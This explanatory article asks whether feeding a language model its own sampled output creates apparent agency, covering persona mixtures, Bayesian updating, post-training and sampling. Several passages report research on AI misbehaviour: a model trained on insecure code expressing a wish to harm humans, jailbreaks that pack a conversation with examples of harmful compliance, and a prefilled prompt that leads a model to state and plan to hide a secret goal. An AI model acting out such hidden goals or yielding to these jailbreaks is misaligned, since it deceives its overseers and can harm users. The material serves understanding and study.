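# Autoregressive generation and one-shot probability queries: does feeding a language model its own output make it act like an agent?

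## Generating text and scoring a statement

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word, and a model's vocabulary contains between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand of them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their replies by running such a network repeatedly. Each run adds one token to the text, and the longer text becomes the input to the next run. Someone can also give the same network a single fixed statement or question and read off a probability, without feeding anything back. Chatbots often strike their users as agents, things that follow plans and prefer some results to others, and researchers disagree about how much of that impression depends on feeding the network its own output.

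### How a model writes

Given the tokens written so far, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, the network returns P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token. A separate operation then picks one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares this operation to throwing a dart at random at a line of length 1. The line is divided into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability. A token with probability 0.45 covers 45% of the line, so the dart usually hits a different token, even when that token is the most likely one. The software appends the token the dart hits and runs the network again.

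In autoregressive generation, a language model uses its own earlier output as input for later predictions. This is called self-conditioning, and the whole cycle is called the feedback loop. The model's parameters stay the same throughout a reply and only the text changes between steps, so any effect of the loop must come through the text.

Users can often adjust the sampling by setting a temperature, written T. The sampler raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, which amounts to greedy choice, where the most probable token is always appended.

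Greedy choice removes randomness from generation but keeps the feedback loop. Aboulalaâ notes that greedy text tends to repeat itself, because each chosen token changes the context in a way that favours choosing it again. Unadjusted sampling can instead pick implausible tokens. If these together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a reply of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and every later prediction then depends on it. Most deployed systems therefore discard the least likely tokens before sampling.

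### Base models, post-training and prefills

Developers train a language model in stages. The first stage produces a base model, which is trained only to predict text from a large corpus. The text before each predicted token always comes from the corpus during this stage, so the model's output doesn't feed back into its input. That feedback loop starts when someone uses the model to generate text.

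Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, human preferences between answers, or rewards for getting tasks right. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) explains that this changes the aim of training. A base model should match how often people write each continuation. Rewards are given to single responses, so the model's average reward would be highest if it put all its probability on the best-scoring one. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model.

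*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pre-training as teaching the model to simulate many characters, and post-training as bringing out and refining one of them, the Assistant. A persona here is the character or author that the model's text seems to come from.

Text is on-policy if the model generated it and off-policy if it came from anywhere else, such as a user's message, a web page or another model's answer. The label also depends on context. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, took the words "Haggis is" from a model's answer to a request to describe haggis and placed them at the start of its answer to a request to think of any food. The words were on-policy in the first answer but off-policy in the second, because the researchers had inserted them.

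A prefill is text placed at the start of the model's turn as if the model had written it. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a reference page for programmers, gives an example in which a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun is followed by a reply that already begins "The best answer is (". The model continues from the bracket, so its next token will very probably be a letter. Prefills are convenient for experimenters because they put chosen words where the model's own would be.

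Commercial providers are restricting this kind of control. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for 7 October 2026, a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 that sets the temperature or includes a prefill can return an error. Experiments on the feedback loop are easier to run on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

### Three probabilities for one sentence

The other procedure is the probability query, which requests the probability of one fixed statement and does not feed the answer back into the model. "The probability of a statement" has at least three meanings, and the resulting values can differ by many orders of magnitude. LawZero, a non-profit AI safety organisation, uses the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030".

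One meaning of a statement's probability is the probability of its exact words, which is the probability of the first token multiplied by that of each later token given the ones before it. If "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" had twelve tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, the product would be one in a trillion. That number depends very little on the chance of rain. "It will not rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" would also have a tiny probability, because hardly anyone writes either sentence. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) argues that "The moon emerges" should be more probable than the equally grammatical "The moons emerge", since writers on Earth more often have one moon to write about. In the paper's framework, the probability of a string depends partly on how likely anyone is to express its message.

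The probability a model assigns to an answer also depends on how the answer is worded. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) showed that probability is split between synonyms such as "computer" and "PC", so a correct answer can score lower than a wrong one.

Scoring a sentence this way does involve conditioning, since the network uses "It will rain in" when it predicts "Montreal". But whoever wrote the query chose all the words beforehand, so the network can score every position in a single run. Generating text takes a new run for each token, because the input to each run includes the token that the software drew after the previous run.

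A second meaning comes from turning the sentence into a question, "Will it rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030?", and comparing "Yes" with "No" as the next token. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, uses this measure:

log-odds = log(total probability of "Yes" tokens) − log(total probability of "No" tokens)

The total probabilities for "Yes" and "No" include upper- and lower-case spellings, with and without a leading space. Suppose the "Yes" tokens have a total probability of 0.18, the "No" tokens 0.72, and all other tokens 0.10. The log-odds are then log(0.18/0.72), or about −1.39 in natural logarithms. A value of zero would mean that "Yes" and "No" were equally likely, and a negative value means that "No" is more likely.

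The third meaning is the probability that it will in fact rain. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives 0.05 as a sample output for this sentence from the Scientist AI, a proposed system that would estimate this probability. LawZero points out that ordinary language models do not natively provide it, because their token probabilities concern how a text will continue.

Wagner and Abend object to the common research practice of treating the log-odds as a stand-in for the chance of rain. For example, a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 30% and earns a point for each correct yes-or-no answer should answer "No" every time. Anyone who took the frequency of "No" for the forecaster's estimate would conclude that rain was impossible. Rewarding a model for good answers in post-training creates similar pressure. Base models have a different problem, because people do not report the world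 evenly. Language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

This objection limits what log-odds can show about the weather. They can still indicate which answer the model is inclined to give, and most experiments on the feedback loop need to measure that.

Wagner and Abend prefer that the model write out its estimate, as in "5%". They concede that these probabilities are often badly calibrated, meaning that events given 5% do not happen about 5% of the time, but they cite evidence that written figures do better than token probabilities. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) also lists the written number as a separate quantity from the probability of any token or phrase. The written number is also generated text, which matters for the present question. If the model writes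 "0.05" in several tokens, it conditions on the first when it predicts the next, and if it reasons for a page beforehand, it conditions on the whole page.

### The same question, both ways

Put the Montreal question through each procedure, with the invented probabilities above.

To generate an answer, the software gives the network the question and a marker that opens the model's turn. The network returns 0.18 for "Yes" and 0.72 for "No". The software samples from these probabilities and happens to draw "Yes", the less likely of the two. It appends "Yes" to the input and runs the network again. The network now predicts what follows "Yes", perhaps a comma, and a few tokens later the text may be giving reasons to expect rain. If the software had drawn "No", the second input would have differed by one token, and the text would probably have given reasons to expect no rain. If the user then asks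 whether to book an outdoor concert for that day, the earlier answer is still part of the input.

To score the question, the software gives the network the same text, and the network returns the same 0.18 and 0.72. The software computes −1.39, records it and stops. A query about the concert starts from a new input that does not include the first result.

Generating text and scoring a statement are identical until the end of the model's first run. They differ once the sampled answer is added to the next input, so the loop can affect only the tokens after the first. Someone who cannot see a model's probabilities can estimate them by asking for a one-word answer to the same question a thousand times in fresh conversations and counting the results. Each answer is sampled, but none influences the others.

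A query is stateless when its answer depends only on that query and not on any record of earlier ones. Programmers use the word more loosely. For example, Anthropic describes its interface as suited to "stateless multi-turn conversations", in which the caller sends the earlier turns with each new request. These turns include the model's own answers, so its output still feeds back into its input.

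### What would count as an agent

Apparent agency can be defined by four observable behaviours: keeping to a plan, staying consistent, coordinating many steps, and favouring some outcomes over others. A model that writes a computer program might show all four. It might state an order of work and follow it, avoid contradicting what it wrote earlier, make a function in one file fit the call to it in another, and change the code until a failing test passes. The word "apparent" leaves open whether anything further underlies the behaviour.

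There is no agreed definition of an agent to check these marks against. *The Scientist AI*, a LawZero overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, calls a system agentic to the extent that it scores high on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which is a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a model with internet access can send email. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, other things being equal. Intelligence covers learning, memory and inference. By this standard, a model trained only to match human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but Fornasiere and colleagues add that text sampled from it often shows agentic behaviour because it imitates the humans who wrote the training text, who are agents.

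*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) lists seven earlier characterisations of agents and proposes an eighth, that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Its example is a mouse that can go left or right, with the cheese on the right nine times in ten. If the cheese were usually on the left and the mouse knew this, it would go left. Even a rock that fits a pipe well enough to block it would not adjust if the pipe were wider.

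Some of the test's results look odd. An ordinary thermostat fails because it would not adapt if the heater started to cool the room, but the thermostat together with its designers passes. A policy learned by trial and error and then frozen also generally fails, although its training process passes. A finished language model is frozen too, but its case is less clear than the thermostat's, because a prompt can describe how the consequences of its actions have changed, and its answer may change in response.

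Neither definition mentions a feedback loop. The four marks are easier to test, because we can check whether each one requires the loop. A single probability query has no second step, so it cannot show a plan being carried out. This does not settle whether the loop creates the plan or only reveals an existing one. Consistency and preference can be tested without the loop by asking many related questions in separate queries and comparing the scores.

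There are three views of what the loop contributes. The first is that the drawn words build the persona. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares this to a game of twenty questions in which the answers narrow down an object that nobody chose at the outset. The second is that the trained network already assigns a probability to every possible text, by the chain rule of probability, and the loop merely draws one of them. The third is that the loop matters because post-training has adapted the model to it, so that the model processes its own text differently from other text. Asvin G. and Lindsey offer evidence for this third view.

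## The view that sampled words build the persona

Developers train base models on text by millions of people who disagree with one another, and most documents don't begin with a description of their author. To predict the rest of a document well, a model has to work out from the words so far what kind of person is writing. When the model generates text, some of those words are its own. According to the first view, personas form because the sampler draws a few words partly by chance, those words suit some authors better than others, and later predictions favour the authors they suit.

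### A mixture of authors

The view becomes precise if we treat the model as a mixture of possible authors. Let z stand for the author of a text. The author is a latent variable, an unobserved fact that explains the observed text. The probability of a text is then

P(text) = Σ P(z) P(text | z), summed over all authors z

where P(z) is how common authors of type z are, and P(text | z) is the probability that such an author would write this text. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each author in light of the text so far, which is the posterior:

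P(z | text) = P(z) P(text | z) / P(text)

The prediction for the next token is a weighted average of what each possible author would write, where the weights are the posterior probabilities of the authors given the text so far. Each sampled token is added to the text, which changes these weights and therefore the next prediction.

Suppose there are only two authors, A and B, who are equally common and answer a series of yes-or-no questions about whether various taxes should rise. A answers "yes" 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. The probability that the first answer is "yes" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the sampler draws "yes", the posterior for A rises to 0.9, because A was nine times as likely as B to give that answer. The probability of a second "yes" is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After a second "yes", the posterior for A is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.988.

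| "Yes" answers so far | Posterior for author A | Probability that the next answer is "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.890 |
| 3 | 0.9986 | 0.899 |
| 4 | 0.9998 | 0.900 |

Multiplying the last column gives 0.295, the probability of five "yes" answers in a row. Five "no" answers are equally probable, so all five answers agree 59% of the time. (A shorter route to the same figure is that a single author in effect writes all five, and 0.9⁵ is 0.59.)

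If the same model is asked the same five questions, each in its own fresh conversation, every answer comes from the undecided blend. Each is then "yes" with probability 0.5, and all five agree 2 × 0.5⁵ of the time, or about 6%. The network and its probabilities are the same in both cases, so the difference of 53 percentage points in agreement comes entirely from letting earlier answers into the input.

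Feeding a model its own output can't make the text more consistent than its author would be. A and B each depart from their usual answer 10% of the time, so 41% of their five-answer series contain answers that disagree.

### Evidence that models infer an author

Andreas (2022) built a small version of this situation in *Language Models as Agent Models*. Three kinds of author contributed equally to an imaginary encyclopedia. A-type authors believed one set of propositions, B-type authors believed a different set, and O-type authors believed everything in both, even where the two sets contradicted each other. Each article listed ten propositions by one author, with no byline. Andreas trained a small LSTM, an older type of network, on 10,000 articles and then sampled new ones from it.

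Of the sampled articles, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and 36% only an O-type author. The articles contradicted one another, but most were individually coherent. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy, although the training data never mentioned authors.

One of Andreas's results fits less well with the view that sampled words build the persona. Setting the network's starting state to its average state over A-type articles made it write A-type propositions 89% of the time. An experimenter can therefore choose which type of author the network writes as before it samples any words, so sampling is only one way to give it a persona.

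In ordinary generation, though, nobody sets the starting state. Andreas points out that a human writer has beliefs before producing sentences, while the author implied by a model's text emerges gradually as the model samples tokens. Andreas's example is a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". If the sampler happens to draw the unlikely word "sentient", a good continuation has to reflect whatever else a believer in sentient rutabagas would probably believe.

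Large models seem to weigh evidence in roughly this way. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight assistant, up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant's side had answered as a particular persona would, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. They then measured the probability that the next answer would fit the persona too. Their model of the results uses Bayes' rule in its logarithmic form:

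log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

In the tax example, each "yes" adds log 9, about 2.2, to the log odds of author A, and each "no" subtracts the same amount. Bigelow and colleagues had to relax this rule slightly, because evidence in the real model grew more slowly than the number of examples. With that correction, their predictions correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98 on held-out data.

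The answers in this experiment came from a dataset, so the result shows that a model adjusts to answers in the assistant's turns, but not whether it adjusts the same way to answers it sampled itself. The mixture calculation assumes that it does, because it treats a randomly sampled word as if an author had chosen it.

### Simulators and simulated characters

*Role-Play with Large Language Models*, by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, gives the best-known account of chatbots based on this view. It distinguishes a simulator from its simulacra, the characters it produces. The simulator is the base model together with autoregressive sampling and a user interface, and the simulacra come into being only when it runs. The feedback loop is therefore part of what makes up a character, and a network that nobody is sampling from has no characters.

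Shanahan and his co-authors compare the system to an improvising performer rather than an actor who has studied a part. Many characters are compatible with the conversation so far, and each new token rules some out. The possible continuations form a branching tree, and ordinary sampling follows one path through it. A user who regenerates a reply goes back to an earlier branching point and may get a different character.

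In this view, the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, but a simulacrum can appear to have them to the extent that it convincingly plays a character who does. If the model outputs "I want to help you", the desire belongs to the character. The view's proponents admit that this distinction matters less once the system can send email, because a role-played threat may have the same effects as a sincere one.

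They explicitly limit their argument to base models. Marks and colleagues' persona selection model extends the account to assistants that have had extensive post-training, which are what most people use. In their formal statement, pre-training teaches the model a distribution over personas, which serves as P(z). Each post-training example then acts as evidence about the Assistant. If developers train the model to give answer y to request x, personas that would have answered y become more probable and the others less so. The result is a posterior over versions of the Assistant.

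This explains some otherwise puzzling results. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, and it went on to express a desire to harm humans, though none of the training examples mentioned harming anyone. People who slip security holes into other people's programs are more likely than average to be malicious, so the examples raised the probability of a malicious author, and such an author would express malice on other subjects too. When the researchers changed the requests to ask explicitly for insecure code, the broader malice did not appear. An obliging programmer would also write insecure code if asked, so the examples no longer favoured a malicious one.

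Marks and colleagues say that the result of post-training is still a distribution, so chance and context continue to affect which version of the Assistant a reply simulates. They don't claim that the Assistant is a single coherent character in all contexts. On their account, a jailbreak that fills the conversation with examples of the Assistant obeying harmful requests works because it supplies overwhelming evidence that this Assistant obeys every request.

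A much shorter text can be enough to build a persona. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model supplied the goal, "making paperclips", and added some thoughts on how to keep it hidden. They find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded an interest in paperclips. But stories about dangerous AI often feature a machine obsessed with paperclips, and an AI character with a secret goal probably comes from such a story.

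*R²A* (2026) writes the persona selection model as an integral over persona states. The integrand is the probability of selecting a persona times the probability of that persona producing the text. This is the same mixture of authors as before, but with a continuous range of authors instead of a list. The formula describes the model's behaviour and doesn't require the network to contain separate parts for choosing a persona and acting it out.

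### How a written plan affects later text

Keeping to a plan seems the hardest of the four marks of apparent agency to get from a next-token predictor, because a plan concerns text that doesn't exist yet. In the mixture model, the words "First I will list the costs, then the benefits" in a reply both describe what should come next and provide evidence that the author is someone who announces plans, and people who announce plans tend to follow them.

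As an invented example, suppose half of all authors are planners and half are drifters. Planners open with a plan 40% of the time and drifters 10% of the time, so if a text opens with a plan, the posterior probability that its author is a planner is 0.8. If planners carry out each announced step 95% of the time and drifters 50%, the first step will follow the plan with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. If it does, the posterior rises to 0.88 and the second step will follow the plan with probability 0.90. If the first step departs from the plan, the posterior falls to 0.29 and the probability that the second step follows the plan falls to 0.63.

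Following the plan and departing from it are therefore both self-reinforcing. A person who writes down a plan has usually formed it beforehand. The model in this example need not have, because the sampler could have drawn a different opening, and a different plan would have guided the reply just as firmly. The plan affects later steps because it is in the text, so deleting it from the input before the second step would remove its influence, except for whatever the first step had preserved.

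### Early draws and late draws

In the tax example, resampling from the first answer onward produces the other author half the time. Resampling after one "yes" produces author B 10% of the time, and after two, about 1%. If the view is right, resampling a reply should often change the character near the beginning but rarely near the end.

The log-odds add up here, so the order of the answers does not affect the total. If someone changed the first of five "yes" answers to "no" and left the other four in place, the probability of a sixth "yes" would fall only from 0.900 to 0.899, exactly as if they had changed the fifth. An early draw matters because later draws depend on it, so an experiment that edits an early word but keeps the original continuation would miss almost all of the effect.

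What counts as "early" also depends on how unusual the character is. Suppose author B is one author in a thousand instead of one in two. Three "no" answers would then leave B at 42%, and only a fourth would make B the more probable author, at 87%. Bigelow and colleagues measured curves with this shape. The first few examples of an unusual persona changed the model's answers slowly, the next ones changed them fast, and later ones added little. This is the closest evidence for the prediction about early and late draws, although the experiment involved no resampling.

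The view also implies that a model asked a single question has no settled character. In the tax example, the first answer is "yes" with probability 0.5, but neither author in the mixture answers "yes" half the time, so it would be wrong to read 0.5 as the opinion of a moderate. The twenty-questions comparison rests on the same idea.

Sampled words sometimes fail to settle what the model writes next. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, wrote in its reasoning that this was correct, began its answer with "No", and then apologised and reversed itself. A writer who has just worked out that the sum is right should almost never continue with "No". Their best guess is that the model has learned both that the Assistant is knowledgeable and that it answers "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, and can't combine these incompatible traits into a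 believable character.

That may be true, but it points to a weakness in the mixture model. With enough kinds of author, including confused ones like Andreas's O-type, a mixture can fit any text after the fact. The model is more convincing when it predicts something in advance, as with the insecure code.

### The same character in fresh conversations

One objection to this view is that Claude or ChatGPT has much the same manner and opinions in every new conversation, before it has written a word. If the sampled words built the persona, it should differ noticeably from one conversation to the next. *On the functional self of LLMs* describes post-trained models as falling into "consistent persona basins". It leaves open whether they also acquire a functional self, meaning a lasting cluster of values and preferences distinct from the Assistant. The alternatives it lists are that the model has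 fully absorbed the Assistant persona, or that there is no consistent self and the Assistant is only the default among many personas.

Studies of personas that researchers specify in a prompt have found different degrees of stability. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played characters with different levels of ADHD symptoms in separate conversations. The assigned persona accounted for about 90% of the variation in scores, while differences between conversations under identical conditions accounted for only about 7%. *PICon* (2026) asked commercial and academic persona systems the same basic questions again in a new session and found less stability. Consistency averaged 0.92 for DeepPersona, 0.55 for Character.ai and 0.31 for Consistent LLM.

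Consistent LLM did even worse, at 0.15, with greedy choice and the questions in a shuffled order. Greedy choice involves no random draws, so the likely cause is the new order, which also changes which of the system's own answers come before each question. This gives some support to the first view. The result for *Stable Personas* does not count against this view, because the description of the character was in the input every time.

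However, a default assistant is recognisable without a description. The usual reply is that post-training has narrowed P(z). The model still draws from a mixture of authors, but one kind now makes up nearly all of it, so a new conversation almost always starts with the same author.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the formula for how reward training does this in the ideal case:

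trained probability ∝ base probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β is larger when developers penalise the model less for moving away from the base model. Suppose everything author A writes earns one more point of reward than anything author B writes. At β = 4.6, training multiplies the odds of A by about 100, so an even mixture becomes 99% A. A slight preference for A among the people who rate the answers can have this effect if β is large enough.

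Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, observed something like this in Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released versions from each stage of training. They sorted replies to personal problems into five advisory personas, including a supportive and reassuring one called the Healer. The base model wrote as the Healer in 26.9% of replies, and the finished assistant did so in 74.0%. Most of the increase came in the first stage of post-training, which trained the model on example answers.

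For three leading models of late 2025, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the share was between 91.3% and 99.8%, compared with 46.2% for human advisers on Reddit. Kumar and colleagues also calculated an effective number of personas, the exponential of the entropy. An even mixture of two authors would score 2, and a 99-to-1 mixture would score 1.06. Humans scored 3.87, and the three models scored between 1.01 and 1.45.

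These personas are attitudes taken in single replies, which is less than a whole character. The figures also depend on an AI judge. In Olmo, the share of Healers rose under all three judges tested, but only one showed the overall fall in diversity.

Instruction-tuned models also write less varied fiction. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) asked base models and their instruction-tuned counterparts for many stories beginning "Once upon a time". The tuned models' stories varied much less in features such as setting, and in most cases the larger tuned models varied least. The loss of diversity also depends on the training examples developers choose. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed Olmo 3 through three lines of post-training and found that the same training method had different effects with different data.

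Post-training probably does more than change the proportions of the mixture, though. Dierking and colleagues trained three models to favour one side in various cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at arguing the other side when told to, and often could no longer tell which of two answers expressed it. Making collectivist authors rarer shouldn't stop a model from recognising a collectivist answer, so the training must have damaged the model's knowledge of those authors, P(text | z), or its access to that knowledge. Marks and colleagues also think it is somewhat too strong to say that post-training only reweights what the base model had learned.

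Narrowing P(z) answers the objection, but it also greatly reduces the feedback loop's effect. If 99% of authors in the tax example are type A, five answers in a loop still all agree 59% of the time, because one author still writes all five. Five answers in separate conversations now all agree 56% of the time, up from 6%. The loop therefore adds only about 3 percentage points of agreement, down from 53.

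An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that preferences, too, can be present before any sampling. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user message saying that a coin flip would decide between two tasks, one the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The message broke off just before the result. In one version, heads meant calculating a dice probability and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The base model typically gave each result about a 50% chance. This word was the first the model sampled, and it was part of the user's turn, so no earlier output could have built the preference.

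## The view that sampling only draws from a distribution already there

Claude Sonnet 4.5's preference for "heads" was in its probabilities before it sampled a word. A more skeptical account of the feedback loop extends this to everything a model writes. The trained network and the prompt together fix a probability for every possible text, so on this account sampling only picks one of those texts and adds nothing. The mathematics is elementary and correct, but it's less clear how much it shows about the models people use, which sharpen their probabilities, reason before they answer and get replies from the outside world.

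### Drawing a text one token at a time

The multiplication that scores a sentence's exact words is an application of the chain rule of probability, which holds for a text of any length:

P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

Karan and Du (2025) note in *Reasoning with Sampling* that drawing each token from its conditional probability produces a sample from the distribution over whole texts. The sample follows that distribution exactly.

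*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correspondence also runs the other way, so any distribution over whole texts can be converted into next-token predictions. The probability of a beginning is the sum of the probabilities of all texts that share it. Dividing that sum by the probability of the beginning one token shorter gives a next-token prediction. When we multiply these predictions together, everything cancels except the probability of the whole text. Each distribution over texts therefore has exactly one matching set of next-token predictions.

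In the tax example, the loop produced five "yes" answers with probability 0.295. Someone could get the same probabilities without a loop by listing all 32 possible series of five answers, having the network score each one, and drawing one series at random in proportion to the scores. All five answers would agree 59% of the time, as they do in the loop.

Nobody can enumerate every possible reply for real text, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰⁰ replies of 500 tokens. The loop avoids the enumeration by choosing one token at a time and ignoring every text that begins differently. On the deflationary view, the loop only reduces the computation needed.

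On this view, generation is a series of probability queries, and after each one the sampler draws a token and appends it to the text. If the sampler's random numbers were fixed in advance, they and the prompt would determine the entire reply, although nobody could find out what it was without running the loop.

The chain rule also explains how a next-token prediction can reflect much later parts of the text, since the probability of a first token is a sum over every text that begins with it. Blondel and colleagues apply this to post-training, where rewards are given for whole responses. Suppose a base model opens its replies with A or B equally often, and half of the replies that open with A are rewarded, but only a tenth of those that open with B. Training multiplies the probability of each rewarded reply by ten and then rescales. The weight on A becomes 0.5 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5) = 2.75 and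 the weight on B becomes 0.5 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9) = 0.95, so the ideal trained model opens with A 74% of the time. A becomes more likely because replies that open with it are rewarded more often, and a single probability query would reveal this shift towards A. A real network only approximates the ideal, and Blondel and colleagues derive bounds on the error.

### Why a model's own draws carry no news

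After drawing "yes" twice, the model in the tax example assigns a 98.8% probability to author A. Both answers came from its own predictions, even though it seems to have learned something.

Write P(z | text) for the posterior of author z before the next token, and P(z | text, w) for the posterior after token w. Now average the later posterior over all the tokens the model might draw, weighting each by its probability:

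Σ P(w | text) P(z | text, w) = Σ P(z, w | text) = P(z | text), summed over all tokens w

The average posterior after a draw equals the posterior before it. A quantity with this property is called a martingale, and a gambler's fortune in a fair game is the standard example. In the tax example, the posterior for A starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. After two answers it is 0.988 with probability 0.41, 0.5 with probability 0.18 and 0.012 with probability 0.41, so the average is still 0.5. In the long run the posterior for A ends up close to 1 or close to 0 in almost every conversation, and the two outcomes are equally likely.

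A conversation in which a model's answers express steadily more confidence that taxes should rise contains no new evidence about taxes. Sampling has only selected one of the continuations already in the model's distribution. Someone who reads a single conversation can easily miss this, because the growing confidence looks the same as it would in a person's answers.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, illustrate the point with a drug trial. A company has results for 50 of its 100 patients, has a language model invent the other 50, and bases its decision on all 100. The invented patients add no information about the drug. The model's prediction for the next patient, averaged over many sets of invented patients, should therefore match its prediction from the 50 real ones. If it doesn't, the model has changed its prediction merely by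 querying itself, which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination.

The martingale tests use the model's predictions, because a real network doesn't output a posterior over authors. The chain rule doesn't guarantee the martingale property for predictions. For example, a network could answer "yes" half the time to the first question and 70% of the time to every later one, regardless of its earlier answers. It would obey the chain rule, but its average prediction would move from 0.5 to 0.7. The average stays the same if the answers are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint probability, as when one author answers a series of similar questions.

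### Sharpened sampling

Drawing tokens one at a time is equivalent to drawing whole texts only if the sampler uses the network's probabilities unchanged, and many deployed systems adjust them. At a temperature of 0.5, the sampler squares each probability and rescales. After one "yes" in the tax example, the probability of a second rises from 0.82 to 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.03), or 0.95. All five answers then match 92% of the time, whereas either author alone would give five matching answers only 59% of the time. Sampling at low temperature can therefore produce more consistent answers than any author in the mixture would give.

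Low temperature also breaks the martingale property. Suppose author A starts with probability 0.60 instead of 0.50. The first answer should be "yes" with probability 0.58, but at a temperature of 0.5 it is "yes" with probability 0.66. The average posterior for author A over these sharpened draws is 0.66, so the model's own output has shifted the average towards the author who was already more probable.

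Sampling at low temperature differs from sampling from a sharpened distribution over whole texts, in which every text's probability is raised to a power. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof, based on the fact that the sampler rescales at every step by a factor that depends on the words so far. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) uses an example in which a model can open with a plan, at probability 0.4, or with a guess, at 0.6. At a temperature of 0.25, it opens with the guess 84% of the time. Suppose the plan has one certain continuation, while the guess has six equally likely ones, so that each full text starting with the guess has probability 0.1. Raising the probabilities of whole texts to the fourth power gives 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 for the plan and 6 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0006 for all the guesses together, so a text drawn from the sharpened distribution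 opens with the plan 98% of the time.

Karan and Du built a sampler that aims for this second kind of sharpening. It repeatedly picks a random position in a draft, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on how probable the two versions are. Used on base models without further training, the sampler nearly matched a standard form of reward training on mathematics problems and beat it on programming problems. This supports the deflationary view, because the good solutions were already in the base model's distribution but ordinary sampling was unlikely to draw them.

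### How coherent trained models are

Falck and colleagues gave models such as Llama-2-7B and GPT-4 the results of 50 coin flips and had them generate more. Over 25 further flips, most models passed the test, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100, they drifted more often. Small faults add up over a long text, so a 1% chance of going astray at each step becomes a 63% chance of going astray at least once in 100 steps.

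Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, found a different pattern on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. The average prediction drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift lowered accuracy on a test of common sense, where the answers favoured by these long series were right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the researchers asked only once. When they first put five independently drawn answers into the prompt, accuracy returned to 78%. Some of the early drift may come from the unusual instruction to keep answering, which also included a sample of what the output might look like. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a settled average doesn't prove the model has become coherent, because coherence also requires other things.

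Newer models do well on a related test. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven of them for the probability of a claim, and separately for the probabilities needed to work it out, such as whether a news source was careful and how likely the claim was if it was or wasn't. Coherent answers satisfy P(claim) = Σ P(z) P(claim | z). This is the identity behind the martingale property, with the claim in place of the author and the unobserved fact z in place of the drawn word. GPT-6.1 Sol missed by 0.08 in log-odds on average and Claude Opus 5.5 by 0.12, or less than two percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed by 0.37. The models reasoned in writing before giving each probability, so the result applies to their answers after reasoning, not to their raw token probabilities.

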